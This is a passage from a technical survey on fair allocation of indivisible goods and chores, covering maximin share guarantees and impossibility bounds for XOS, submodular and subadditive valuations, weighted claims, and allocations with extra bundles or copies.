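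Agent i reserves nothing in this case. Li and Sun cap the prices of expensive goods when computing fractional shares, which limits the rounding loss, and use the original prices again to value the rounded bundle. They prove that a threshold of A/(2A − α) is enough and that her fractional value is at least 1/(1 + L). She therefore meets the target if

A/(2A − α) < 1/(1 + L), or equivalently α < (1 − L)A.

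Since (1 − L)A is greater than (5/6)(1 − 2α), it is enough that α ≤ (5/6)(1 − 2α), which gives α ≤ 5/16.

The hardest case is a bundle that has lost one good to a pair but contains no goods reserved by others. If its three most valuable goods together meet the target, the agent can reserve them. Otherwise, if reserving nothing does not clearly work, Li and Sun compare reserving nothing, reserving the most valuable good, and reserving the second most valuable. They show that the average of the three contributions, weighted 2:2:1, is positive. At least one of the choices therefore works, though they do not determine which.

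The reservation argument relies on disjoint MMS bundles, so the 5/16 guarantee applies only to the maximin share. For the APS, Feige and Grinberg's guarantees of 4/17 for every n and more than 11/40 for large n remain the best for XOS valuations. Li and Sun leave open whether reservations can improve these guarantees.

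## Why no more than half is possible for XOS and subadditive valuations

The 5/16 guarantee for XOS valuations cannot be raised above 1/2, and an instance with two agents and four goods proves this. The goods form a square, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them. Agent 1 wants a complete row, {a, b} or {c, d}. Agent 2 wants a complete column, {a, c} or {b, d}. Each agent values a bundle at the number of goods it contains from one of her two pairs, whichever pair gives the larger number.

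Each agent's maximin share is 2, because she can divide the goods into her two pairs. But every row shares a good with every column, so the agents cannot both get a complete pair. At least one agent therefore gets a bundle worth at most 1 to her, which is half her share.

Each valuation is the larger of two additive valuations, one for each pair, so it is XOS and therefore subadditive. It is not submodular. For agent 1, good d adds nothing to {a} but adds 1 to {a, c}.

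An additive agent with a share of 2 would value the four goods together at 4 or more, so she would value at least one of the two rows at 2 or more. But Agent 2 values all four goods together at only 2, and each row at 1.

### The same bound for any number of agents

Ghodsi and colleagues extended the example to every n ≥ 2. They number 2n goods from 1 to 2n around a circle, which can be divided into pairs of neighbors in two ways. The first n − 1 agents want the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, …, {2n − 1, 2n}. The last agent wants the pairs shifted by one place, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …, {2n, 1}. Each agent again values a bundle at the largest number of goods it contains from any one of her pairs, so every agent's maximin share is 2.

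Suppose everyone gets more than 1. Then each of the first n − 1 agents holds one of their pairs, which leaves at most one of those pairs for the last agent. She values it at 1, because its two goods belong to different pairs of hers. So some agent always gets at most half of her share.

For this instance, Ghodsi and colleagues printed a slightly different formula that gives every set of three or more goods the value 2. With three or more agents, that valuation is subadditive but not XOS. If it were XOS, three goods from three different pairs would have supporting prices that sum to 2. But any two of those prices can sum to at most 1, so all three can sum to at most 3/2. Counting goods from a single pair, as above, avoids this problem and leaves the argument unchanged.

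In this instance, all agents but one have the same valuation. Cut-and-choose gives additive agents in that situation their full shares, but an XOS agent gains nothing from choosing first because she values every pair on offer at 1. Feige and Grinberg, and independently Lin and colleagues, proved in November 2026 that αₙ tends to 1 for additive agents as n grows, but for XOS agents αₙ is at most 1/2 for every n ≥ 2.

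In the circle, n − 1 agents can still get their full shares, but Christodoulou and colleagues built a subadditive instance in which at most one agent can get more than half of hers. Its goods are all the lists (r₁, …, rₙ) of n whole numbers from 1 to n, which makes nⁿ goods. Agent i sorts them by the i-th number in the list, so her j-th bundle contains every good with rᵢ = j. She values any set that contains one of these bundles at 1 and every other non-empty set at 1/2.

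This valuation is subadditive because every non-empty set is worth at least 1/2 and no set is worth more than 1. Any bundle of agent i shares goods with any bundle of another agent k, namely the goods whose numbers in positions i and k match the two bundles, so once one agent has a complete bundle, nobody else can have one. For n = 2, this is the four-good example with all values halved.

### Submodular agents lose less

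The circle also gives a bound for submodular agents, but a weaker one. Suppose a single good is worth 1 to an agent, each of her own pairs is worth 2, and any other pair is worth x. If c and d form one of her pairs and a belongs to another, adding d to {a} raises the value by x − 1, and adding d to {a, c} raises it by at least 2 − x. Submodularity requires x − 1 ≥ 2 − x, so x must be at least 3/2.

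Ghodsi and colleagues set x = 3/2 and give any set of three or more goods the value 2. If one agent takes three goods, another gets at most one, worth 1. If everyone takes two, the earlier argument applies and someone gets a pair worth 3/2. Hence, for every n ≥ 2, no guarantee above 3/4 is possible.

For two agents, earlier work had established that 2/3 is the exact answer. Christodoulou and colleagues proved the same impossibility bound for three agents, using small goods s₁, s₂, s₃ and large goods L₁, L₂, L₃. In units where every share is 3, the values are as follows:

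| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| One small good | 1 |
| One large good | 2 |
| Two small goods | 2 |
| Two large goods | 3 |
| A small and a large good that match | 3 |
| A small and a large good that do not match | 2 |
| All three small goods, or any four or more goods | 3 |
| Any other three goods | the value of the best pair among them |

For agents 1 and 2, each small good matches the large good that has the same number. For agent 3, the matches are {s₂, L₁}, {s₃, L₂} and {s₁, L₃}.

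Suppose everyone gets more than 2. No single good is worth that much, so each agent must get exactly two goods. If someone took two large goods, someone else would have two small ones, worth only 2. So each agent has one small and one large good, and the two must match. Agents 1 and 2 then take two of their three matching pairs, and agent 3 values the remaining pair at 2, which is 2/3 of her maximin share.

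For four or more submodular agents, 3/4 remains the best impossibility bound.

### Two agents, then three

Up to four agents with subadditive valuations can always each get at least half of their maximin share. The proof for two agents uses a version of cut-and-choose that also helps with larger groups.

Suppose one agent can divide the available goods into two parts worth at least 1/2 each to her, and another agent values all the goods together at 1 or more. Then the goods can be split so that each agent gets a value of at least 1/2. This is the two-agent lemma.

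Proof. The first agent divides the goods and the second chooses. By subadditivity, the better part is worth at least 1/2 to the second agent, and the first accepts either part. ∎

With shares scaled to 1, any two subadditive agents satisfy these conditions. The agent who divides along her MMS partition even gets her full share. The four-good example rules out a guarantee above 1/2 for the other agent, so α₂ = 1/2 for both XOS and subadditive valuations.

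For three agents, Christodoulou and colleagues add a tool they call a cut, which is any set C of goods. A cut splits each of an agent's MMS bundles into a part inside C and a part outside, and by subadditivity at least one part is worth 1/2 or more. So if the agent has r bundles, at least ⌈r/2⌉ of them have a part worth 1/2 or more on the same side of the cut.

Theorem. Three agents with subadditive valuations always have a 1/2-MMS allocation.

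Proof. Call the agents S, T and Q and scale their shares to 1. Agent S has three MMS bundles, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Agents T and Q each merge two of their three bundles, leaving T₁ and T₂ for T, and Q₁ and Q₂ for Q, each worth at least 1 to its owner.

1. Show the cut T₂ to agent S. At least two of her three bundles have valuable parts on the same side. Suppose these parts lie in T₂. If they lie in T₁ instead, swap the names of T₁ and T₂.
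2. Agent T's other bundle, T₁, contains none of the goods in those two parts. Show T the cut Q₁. Either T₁ ∩ Q₁ or T₁ ∩ Q₂ is worth at least 1/2 to her. Suppose it is T₁ ∩ Q₁, swapping the names of Q₁ and Q₂ if necessary, and give it to her.
3. The remaining goods include all of Q₂, so agent Q values them at 1 or more. They also include both of S's valuable parts, so S can divide the remaining goods into two parts worth at least 1/2 each. By the two-agent lemma, S and Q can both get 1/2. ∎

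This proof gives T and Q slightly more than the theorem requires, because each gets half of what she could secure by dividing the goods into only two bundles. We cannot guarantee this for all three agents. If there are two goods and everyone values any non-empty bundle at 1, each agent could make two bundles worth 1 each, but one of the three must get nothing.

We also cannot always give one of the three agents her full share and the others half of theirs, although cut-and-choose achieves this for two agents. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this with 27 goods arranged in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. Each agent's MMS bundles are the three slices of the cube in her own direction. Part of a slice is worth slightly more or slightly less than 1/2, depending on which goods it contains. These values are chosen so that once one agent has a complete slice, the other two cannot both reach 1/2.

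### Four agents

With a fourth agent R, the proof considers several tentative allocations and draws a conclusion from each one that fails. Agents S and T each merge bundles to get three, while Q and R keep all four.

The cut R₁ ∪ R₂ gives S two valuable parts on the same side. We rename R's bundles if necessary so that both parts avoid R₃ and R₄, and call one of these parts S*. The next cut is S* ∪ R₄, and agent T also has two valuable parts on one side of it. Whichever side that is, her parts avoid at least one of S's two parts and at least one of R₃ and R₄. We rename again so that her parts avoid S* and R₄.

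The tentative allocations now proceed as follows, with R₄ left untouched throughout:

1. Give S* to S and one of T's valuable parts to T. If Q still has two bundles worth at least 1/2 each in what remains, the two-agent lemma serves Q and R. Otherwise, at least three of Q's four bundles have valuable parts within the goods just given to S and T. Those parts avoid T's other valuable part.
2. Give T that other part and give Q one of her three parts. If S still has two bundles worth at least 1/2, the lemma serves S and R. Otherwise, S has two new valuable parts within the goods just given to T and Q, so they avoid Q's other two parts.
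3. Give S one of her new parts and Q her second part. If T still has two bundles worth at least 1/2, the lemma serves T and R. Otherwise, T has a valuable part within the goods just given to S and Q.
4. Give that part to T, the other new part to S, the third part to Q and R₄ to R. These four bundles are disjoint, and each is worth at least 1/2 to its recipient.

Each failed attempt confines an agent's valuable parts to the goods of two other agents, which leaves goods elsewhere free for the next attempt. Since XOS and submodular valuations are subadditive, the result applies to them too. It settles the best possible guarantee for XOS valuations with up to four agents and raises the guarantee for three or four submodular agents from 10/27 to 1/2.

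### Many agents with two valuations

One cut can serve half of a large group when many agents have the same valuation. Christodoulou and colleagues use this to guarantee 1/2 for any number of agents when each has one of two subadditive valuations.

Call the two types S and T, and suppose at least half of the agents are of type S. Split the items into two sides, with the union of ⌊n/2⌋ of type T's MMS bundles on one side and the remaining items on the other. At least half of type S's n bundles have valuable parts on the same side. Give these parts to agents of type S, one each, until the parts or the agents run out. This serves k ≥ n/2 agents.

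The parts lie in only k of type S's bundles, so n − k of those bundles remain intact. The other side of the cut contains at least ⌊n/2⌋ ≥ n − k intact bundles of type T. Every remaining agent can therefore divide the remaining goods into n − k bundles, each worth at least her original share. We repeat the argument with these agents until everyone has a bundle.

The example with 2n goods on a circle uses only two valuations, so 1/2 is the best possible guarantee for instances with two valuations. This holds for every n ≥ 2 and for both XOS and subadditive agents.

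### Goods that matter to only two agents

*Exact and approximate maximin share allocations in multi-graphs* (Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis, 2025) studies another special case, in which at most two agents value each good. It represents agents as points and each good as a line between the only two agents who can value it. Any number of goods can connect the same two agents.

With additive valuations, full shares are always possible in this model. For three or more agents, a simple picking order achieves them. An agent picks the good she values most, and the turn passes to the other agent who wants that good. If that agent has nothing left to pick, any agent who still has a good to pick can go next.

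An agent can lose at most one good before her first turn, since losing it gives her the next pick. After that, she picks a good between any two losses, so her own goods are worth at least as much to her as all the later losses together. Suppose she divides the goods into three bundles as evenly as she can. The early loss is worth no more than the best of these bundles, so her picks and the later losses together are worth at least as much as the other two. Her picks make up at least half of that value. She therefore gets at least her maximin share for three bundles, which is at least her maximin share for n bundles when n ≥ 3.

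XOS and subadditive valuations lead to different answers in this model:

| Valuations | Guarantee | Impossibility bound |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 |
| XOS, two agents | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS, three or more agents | 2/3 | 1 − 1/(⌈n/2⌉ + 1) |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For three and four agents, the upper and lower XOS bounds are both 2/3. Subadditive agents can't be guaranteed as much. Suppose the goods form an n × n grid, two of the n agents want all of them, and the others want nothing. Agent 1's MMS bundles are the rows and agent 2's are the columns. If each of the two values a complete bundle of their own at 1 and every other non-empty set at 1/2, their valuations are subadditive. Only one of them can get more than half, because every row shares a good with every column.

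XOS agents can share the grid with much less loss. We can scale the supporting prices for one of agent 1's rows to sum to 1. The n columns divide the row into n parts, so at least one part has total price at most 1/n. If agent 2 takes that column, agent 1 keeps at least 1 − 1/n of her share. This bound on her loss is a half when n = 2 but shrinks as n grows. In the circle of 2n goods, by contrast, all n agents compete for every good.

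Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis also connect the XOS case to a conjecture about graphs. If the conjecture is true, the loss for XOS agents in their model tends to zero as n grows. For general instances, no one has proved that the best constants for XOS and subadditive valuations differ.

### Five or more agents

Christodoulou and colleagues leave the case of five or more agents open and do not identify a particular obstacle to extending their cuts. A cut serves half of the group at once when there are two valuations, but not when all valuations differ, because the valuable parts it reveals are then known to suit only the agent who was asked.

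The known bounds on αₙ are:

| Number of agents | Submodular | XOS | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 or more | 10/27 to 3/4 | 5/16 to 1/2 | order 1/log* n to 1/2 |

Nobody has found an instance with XOS or subadditive agents, for any n, in which every allocation leaves someone with less than half of her share. The exact constant could therefore be 1/2 for both classes. In their November 2026 paper, Li and Sun still give 1/2 as the impossibility bound for subadditive agents.

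For subadditive valuations, an instance that rules out 1/2 would also lead to a much stronger bound. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that, for each n, αₙ is either exactly 1/2 or at most 1/3. Suppose some instance has no 1/2-MMS allocation. Scale the shares to 1 and replace each agent's values as follows, keeping the empty bundle at 0:

| Old value of a non-empty bundle | New value |
|---|---|
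| below 1/2 | 1/3 |
| from 1/2 to below 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 or more | 1 |

The new valuations are still subadditive. Subadditivity could fail only for the union of two bundles with new values of 1/3. Their old values were below 1/2, so the old value of the union was below 1 and its new value is at most 2/3. Every share is still 1. An allocation that gave everyone more than 1/3 under the new values would give everyone at least 2/3, and hence at least 1/2 under the old values, which is impossible.

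A proof of any guarantee above 1/3 for five subadditive agents would therefore also prove 1/2 for them. This argument does not work for XOS agents, because the new valuation may not be XOS. For example, if four goods are worth 1/4 each and values add, the new value is 1 for all four goods and 2/3 for any three. Supporting prices would have to be at least 1/3 for each good, so they would sum to at least 4/3, which exceeds the value of 1 for all four.

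## Changes to the problem that rule out a constant

In the square of four goods that limits XOS agents to 1/2, an agent who gets only one good of her pair still gets half of the pair's value. Suppose instead that agent 1 values a bundle at 1 if it contains a complete row and at 0 otherwise, and agent 2 does the same with columns. Both have a maximin share of 1, but every row shares a good with every column, so at least one agent gets 0.

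The circle of 2n goods extends this to any number of agents. If each of the first n − 1 agents holds a complete pair, the two remaining goods are not one of the last agent's pairs. So if valuations only have to be monotone, αₙ = 0 for every n ≥ 2.

The two goods in each pair are complements. The singleton reduction remains valid because it needs only monotonicity, but it never applies, since no single good has any value. Cut-and-choose and the 1/5 proof for XOS agents both split a valuable bundle and use subadditivity to find valuable parts, which fails here because each good in a pair is worth 0 on its own.

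Even complements between just two goods at a time are enough. A 2-additive valuation puts a weight on each good and each pair of goods, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the goods and pairs inside it. Nguyen, Nguyen and Rothe (2017), in *Approximate Solutions To Max-Min Fair and Proportionally Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, proved that no constant works for such valuations, even with two agents and three goods. Their instance has the following values, where k can be any number above 2:

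| | {x} | {y} | {z} | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | k | 1 | 1 | k | 1 | k |
| Agent 2 | 1 | k | 1 | k | k | 1 |

Agent 1 can form {x} and {y, z}, and agent 2 can form {y} and {x, z}, so both maximin shares are k. But every allocation of all three goods gives some agent a value of at most 1.

These valuations are not monotone, since adding z to {x} lowers agent 1's value from k to 1. If z could stay unallocated, x and y would be enough to give both agents their full shares. The square gives a monotone example, in which agent 1's value is the number of complete rows in her bundle and agent 2's is the number of complete columns. Each valuation is 2-additive, because it puts a weight of 1 on two pairs and 0 on everything else. In every allocation, at least one agent still gets 0.

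### Chores

Chores are tasks that nobody wants but somebody has to do. Each agent i has a cost cᵢ(S) for every bundle S, and adding chores never lowers it. When she divides the chores into n bundles, she now expects to be left with the most costly one, so her maximin share is

MMSᵢ = min { max { cᵢ(P₁), …, cᵢ(Pₙ) } : (P₁, …, Pₙ) is a partition of M }.

With chores, the factor β is at least 1. A β-MMS allocation assigns every chore and gives each agent a total disutility of at most β times her maximin share. The constant-factor question is whether a single β works for every n.

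If costs are subadditive, every allocation is n-MMS, as *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (2021) points out. Even an agent who does all the chores has a cost of at most the total for her n MMS bundles. So, as with subadditive goods, only a family of instances in which n grows without limit could rule out a constant. Such a family exists for chores, even with submodular costs. Li, Wang and Zhou (2023) proved in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Chores* that no factor below min{n, log m/log log m} is always possible, where m is the number of chores.

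The chores are all the lists (r₁, …, rₙ) of n whole numbers from 1 to n, the same grid that limits subadditive agents to half of their shares of goods. Agent i's cost is the number of different values that appear in position i among her chores. If we picture the grid as a cube cut into n slices in her direction, her cost is the number of slices that contain her chores. This cost is submodular, because a chore that adds a new slice to a bundle also adds a new slice to any smaller bundle inside it. Each agent's share is 1, since she can make each slice a bundle.

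Suppose each agent i enters at most n − 1 of her n slices. Then she avoids some slice rᵢ = lᵢ. The chore (l₁, …, lₙ) lies in all of these avoided slices, so nobody does it, which is not allowed. Some agent therefore enters all n of her slices, which is n times her share. With three agents and 27 chores, for example, someone always enters all three of her slices. Since m = nⁿ, n is at least log m/log log m, which gives the other form of the bound.

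Submodular agents can always get 10/27 of their shares of goods, but the transfer proofs behind such guarantees do not work for chores. These proofs rely on the deletion-loss lemma, which limits how much an agent loses when others take parts of her bundle. With chores, these losses become savings, and a proof would have to show that the savings are large. But in the grid, an agent who holds all nⁿ chores saves nothing by handing over any one of them, because she still has to enter its slice for other chores.

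Li and colleagues guarantee a factor of ⌈log₂ m⌉ for all subadditive costs when ⌈log₂ m⌉ is smaller than n. Each agent in turn picks the ⌈log₂ m⌉ of her n MMS bundles that contain the most remaining chores, and takes those chores. By subadditivity, her cost is at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ times her share. She also removes at least a fraction (log₂ m)/n of the remaining chores, so after n turns at most m(1 − (log₂ m)/n)ⁿ chores are left. This bound is less than 1, so every chore has been taken. With 100 agents and 1,024 chores, for example, each agent takes ten of her 100 bundles, and the bound is 1,024 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.03.

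Some subadditive costs do allow a constant. Li and colleagues prove a factor of 2 for two models. In the first, an agent's cost is the number of equal-sized bins she needs to pack her chores, and in the second, it is the time her machines need to finish her jobs. The factor of 2 is the best possible for bins. Without subadditivity, no finite factor works. An appendix to the 2022 version of *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Chores* gives an example in which two agents must each connect the places they receive into a network. Each agent can divide the four places into two pairs that she can connect at zero cost, but their pairs cross as in the square, so one agent always has a cost of at least 1 although her share is 0.

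With additive costs, a simple picking order achieves a constant factor of 2. The agents take turns picking the remaining chore that costs them least. Each chore an agent picks costs her no more than any of the next n − 1 chores picked. All her picks except the last therefore cost her at most cᵢ(M)/n in total, which is at most her share. The last pick also costs at most her share, because every chore lies in one of her MMS bundles. With submodular costs, both of these lower bounds on the share still hold, but the sum of the costs of single chores can be far more than cᵢ(M). In the grid, the sum is nⁿ, while cᵢ(M) is n.

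Later work lowered the factor for additive chores to 4/3, 11/9 and then 13/11. *Improved Weighted Maximin Share Guarantees for Indivisible Chores* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2025) lists slightly better factors of 19/18 for three agents and 20/17 for four to seven. Ezra and Garbuz found an instance with four agents and eleven chores in which every allocation gives someone at least 31/30 of her maximin share. The best constant for additive chores therefore lies between 31/30 and 13/11, or about 1.033 and 1.182.

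### Unequal claims

Heirs or business partners often have different claims to the goods they divide. Let agent i have a claim wᵢ > 0, where the claims sum to 1. Farhadi, Ghodsi and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods to Asymmetric Agents*, adapt the maximin share by having each agent divide the goods into bundles meant for particular people, in proportion to their claims. Her weighted maximin share is

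WMMSᵢ = max over partitions of [ minⱼ vᵢ(Pⱼ) · wᵢ/wⱼ ].

For example, suppose two agents have claims of 1/3 and 2/3, and the first values five goods at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 9. Her weighted share is 8, because she can set aside two goods worth 4 each for herself and leave 16 for the other agent, exactly twice as much.

With equal claims, this is the ordinary maximin share, and additive agents can all get 7/9 of it. With unequal claims, Farhadi and colleagues proved that the best possible guarantee for n additive agents is 1/n. The following version of their instance has three agents:

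| | Claim | a | b | c | d | e | Weighted share | Anyprice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 2% each | 2 | 2 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 96% | 32 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 96 | 68 |

Agents 1 and 2 would each keep a or b and give c to agent 3. Agent 3 would keep a, b and c and give the others d and e. But agents 1 and 2 have no use for d and e, so each needs one of a, b and c. Agent 3 then gets at most 32 + 2 + 2 = 36, which is 37.5 percent of her weighted share. As the claims of agents 1 and 2 shrink toward zero, this fraction approaches 1/3. With n − 1 agents with small claims and n contested goods, it approaches 1/n.

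The singleton reduction fails here. If agent 1 takes good a and leaves, agent 3's weighted share drops from 96 to 66, because her best remaining division keeps b, c and d for herself and gives e to agent 2. With equal claims, an agent can always discard the bundle that lost a good and still have a full bundle for everyone who remains. In this example, the good comes from the one large bundle that agent 3 set aside for herself, and her other bundles are too small to replace it.

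A picking order guarantees each agent at least 1/n of her WMMS. The agents pick one good at a time, in order of their claims from largest to smallest, and repeat this order until no goods are left. The agent in place i may lose i − 1 goods before her first pick. The partition that defines WMMSᵢ contains i bundles for agents whose claims are at least as large as hers, including her own, and each is worth at least WMMSᵢ to her. At least one of these bundles contains none of her i − 1 favorite goods. The goods other than those favorites are therefore worth at least WMMSᵢ to her, and she gets at least 1/n of that value from her picks.

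The instance depends on good c, which agents 1 and 2 value at 48 times their weighted share. Farhadi and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1/2 when no good is worth more to any agent than her own weighted share.

The weighted share can also be too small. *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* gives the example of an agent with a 99 percent claim to 100 identical goods. If there are 100 other agents, her weighted share is 0, because one of the 101 bundles must be empty. The paper instead proposes the anyprice share, where each agent's budget equals her claim. It shows that additive agents with any claims can all get at least 3/5 of this share. An agent with claim b also gets at least 1/(2 − b) of it, a fraction that approaches 1 as her claim does.

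In the table's example, the adversary can price a, b and c at 1/3 each. Agents 1 and 2 then cannot afford any good they value, so their anyprice share is 0. Agent 3 can afford two of the three goods, along with d and e, which are worth 68 to her in total. Giving her everything satisfies all three agents. In general, an agent with claim b has a positive anyprice share only if she values at least 1/b goods, since otherwise the adversary could price each of them above her budget. An agent with a 2 percent claim would have to value at least 50 goods. The bidding game behind the 3/5 guarantee also replaces the failed reduction, because an agent who takes a valuable good has to pay for it from her budget.

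The anyprice share is one of many possible benchmarks for unequal claims. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* shows that additive agents can each choose a different benchmark and all get at least half of their benchmark's value, provided that each benchmark could always be met if everyone used it. No larger fraction can be guaranteed in general.

For additive chores, unequal claims do not rule out a constant, even for the weighted share. An agent with a larger claim must do more of the work, and agent i's weighted share is the smallest possible value of maxⱼ cᵢ(Pⱼ) · wᵢ/wⱼ over all partitions P. Agents with small claims cannot block an allocation by insisting on a particular item, because an empty bundle satisfies them. The agent with the largest claim can do any single chore at a cost no greater than her share, because the partition that defines her share assigns every chore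 to someone whose claim is no larger than hers.

Earlier guarantees for weighted chores grew first as n and then as log n. In 2025, Li, Wang and Xing proved a factor of 12, and Seddighin and Seddighin independently proved 10.8 by adapting the moving-knife method. *Improving the Bounds on Approximating Weighted Maximin Share for Chores* (Nguyen, Elbassioni and Rothe, 2026) proves the best factor so far, about 4.124. Its proof gives each agent only chores that cost her at most about 1.10 times her weighted share. Linear programming duality then shows that the agents can divide the chores fractionally so that each agent's total cost is at most about 3.02 times her share. Rounding to whole chores adds at most the cost of one allowed chore, which gives 4.12. The paper also constructs instances in which the best possible factor approaches e, about 2.718.

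### More bundles or more copies

An ordinal guarantee promises each agent the full value she can secure when she divides the items into more than n bundles. For additive agents, slightly more than n bundles are enough when n is large. For XOS agents, Akrami, Barman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Maximin-Share Fairness via Resource Augmentation* that there is no function f for which a 1-out-of-f(n) allocation, which meets the guarantee with f(n) bundles, always exists.

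However large d is, we cannot always give every agent the value they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into d bundles and taking the worst one. Suppose the goods form a d × d grid. Agent 1 values a bundle at the largest number of goods it contains from any one row, and agent 2 does the same with columns. Each can divide the goods into d bundles worth d each, but to get a value of d, agent 1 needs a complete row and agent 2 a complete column. Every row crosses every column, so they cannot both succeed. The same holds with more agents if we give the others agent 1's valuation.

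The loss in value can be tiny. If agent 2 takes a complete column, agent 1 can still have all but one good of a row, which is worth 1 − 1/d of the row's value. This loss is compatible with a fractional guarantee but not with an ordinal one. The additive proof lets agents replace a good with any better-ranked one and satisfies anyone left out with the unused goods. It fails in the grid because no good from another row can replace the missing one. For submodular agents, Akrami and colleagues leave open whether any ordinal guarantee exists.

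For chores, dividing into fewer than n bundles makes the guarantee easier to meet, because each bundle costs more. With additive costs, the guarantee can always be met using ⌊9n/11⌋ bundles. With submodular costs, Li and colleagues show that even two bundles can be too many. In their grid of nⁿ chores, an agent who makes d ≥ 2 bundles can group her slices so that each bundle costs at most ⌈n/d⌉, which is less than n, but every allocation gives some agent a bundle that costs her n.

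Another way to keep the full share is to add copies of some goods, as a school might add seats to a popular course. Akrami and colleagues use the grid of nⁿ goods to show how many copies XOS agents may need. Agent i values a bundle at the largest number of goods it contains from any one slice in her direction, so she gets her full share only if she receives a complete slice. Giving every agent a slice takes n slices of nⁿ⁻¹ goods each, or nⁿ goods in total, counting repeats. But (n − 1)ⁿ goods lie in none of these slices, so the agents need that many extra copies of other goods. With three agents, 8 of the 27 goods go unused, and the agents need 8 extra copies. As n grows, the number of extra copies approaches 1/e of the number of goods, or about 37 percent. One good lies in all n slices, so it needs n − 1 extra copies.

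For any monotone valuations, m(1 − 1/n)ⁿ extra copies in total are enough to give every agent one of her own MMS bundles. If each agent receives one of her bundles independently at random, each good has a probability of 1/n of being in a given agent's bundle, so it goes unused with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The bundles contain m goods on average, counting repeats, so the expected number of extra copies equals the expected number of unused goods, which is m(1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Some choice of bundles therefore needs at most that many extra copies.

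Copies do not help with chores because, as *Exact Maximin Share Fairness via Adjusted Supply* (2025) notes, agents can discard duplicates without increasing anyone's burden. The useful relaxation is to leave some chores undone. By the same random choice, no agent's burden need exceed her maximin share if up to m(1 − 1/n)ⁿ chores remain undone.

Additive agents need far fewer copies of goods. Akrami and colleagues first give away any single good that is worth the full share of 1 to some agent, then fill bags up to that value. Whenever an agent takes a bag, the algorithm puts a copy of the last good added to it back among the remaining goods. Without that good, the bag was worth less than 1 to everyone still waiting, so the total value left for each of them falls by less than 1. This removes the overshoot that limits ordinary bag filling to 1/2. The algorithm needs at most n − 1 copies, and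 satisfying at least one agent without copies beforehand reduces this to n − 2. Submodular agents may need at least n − 1. For three additive agents, one copy is always enough and sometimes necessary. Akrami and colleagues leave open whether one extra copy of a single good is enough for any number of additive agents.

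## Why the XOS argument breaks for subadditive valuations

Suppose an agent values every non-empty proper subset of m goods at 1 and all m goods together at 2. This valuation is subadditive, because any two non-empty bundles are worth at least 2 in total. When m is at least 3, it has no supporting prices. Such prices would have to sum to 2 over all the goods and to at most 1 over any m − 1 of them. Each good would then have a price of at least 1, so the prices would sum to at least m, which is more than 2.

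Deleting any one good lowers the value from 2 to 1, so the m separate losses sum to m. The transfer proofs for XOS valuations rely on the deletion-loss lemma, which would limit this sum to 2. Subadditivity gives a weaker bound. If T₁ and T₂ are disjoint parts of a bundle S, then S \ T₁ and S \ T₂ together contain all of S, so their values sum to at least v(S), and the two losses sum to at most v(S). Averaging over all pairs shows that the losses from separately removing k ≥ 2 disjoint parts sum to at most (k/2)·v(S), the same bound that Li and Sun give. The example attains this bound. Since the bound grows with k, dividing the goods into more pieces need not reduce the loss from removing any one piece.

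The proof of the 1/5 guarantee relies on finding, among 2n disjoint pieces, one that can go to a dissatisfied agent with little loss to the others. Suppose each of the other n − 1 agents values her own bundle at 0.38 and any smaller non-empty part of it at 0.19, and every piece contains a good from each of these bundles. Transferring any piece then lowers the others' total value by 0.19(n − 1) and raises the recipient's capped value by at most 0.4. With four or more agents, every such transfer lowers the capped total, so maximizing that total no longer helps the dissatisfied agent.

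### Replacing the valuation with an XOS one

One way around the problem is to replace each agent's valuation with an XOS valuation that never exceeds it. Any bundle that meets a target under the replacement also meets it under the true valuation. The agent's maximin share may be smaller under the replacement, but Ghodsi and colleagues showed that it shrinks by at most a factor logarithmic in the number of goods.

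For one of the agent's MMS bundles, B, we want prices on its goods that have the largest possible sum but never overstate the value of any part of B. In the example with m goods, a price of 1/(m − 1) for each good gives a sum of m/(m − 1), slightly more than half of the bundle's value. In general, by linear programming duality, the largest sum equals the smallest weighted sum of values over all fractional covers of B. A fractional cover assigns weights to parts of B so that the parts containing any given good have a total weight of at least 1, as in the definition of fractional subadditivity.

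Ghodsi and colleagues bound this cost from below by turning a fractional cover of cost C into a real one:

1. Include each part independently with a probability equal to its weight (or 1, if the weight is larger), and take the union. By subadditivity, the expected value of the union is at most C. It misses any given good with probability at most 1/e, which is less than 1/2.
2. Draw ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 2 such unions. The probability that all of them miss a given good is at most 1/(4m), so together they contain the whole of B with probability at least 3/4.
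3. The expected value of everything drawn is therefore at least (3/4)·v(B). By subadditivity, it is also at most (⌈log₂ m⌉ + 2)·C.

With nine or more goods, C is therefore at least v(B)/(2⌈log₂ m⌉), and so is the largest sum of prices. Pricing each of the agent's n MMS bundles this way gives n additive valuations. Their maximum is an XOS valuation that never exceeds her own, and her maximin share under it is at least 1/(2⌈log₂ m⌉) of her original share. The 1/5 guarantee for XOS valuations then becomes a guarantee of 1/(10⌈log₂ m⌉) for subadditive ones. A better XOS constant, such as 5/16, improves only the factor in front of the logarithm.

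The logarithm is unavoidable in this method. Feige (2007), in *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive*, mentions covering problems as a source of subadditive valuations that are not XOS. In these problems, the value of a bundle is the smallest number of ground sets from a fixed family that cover it.

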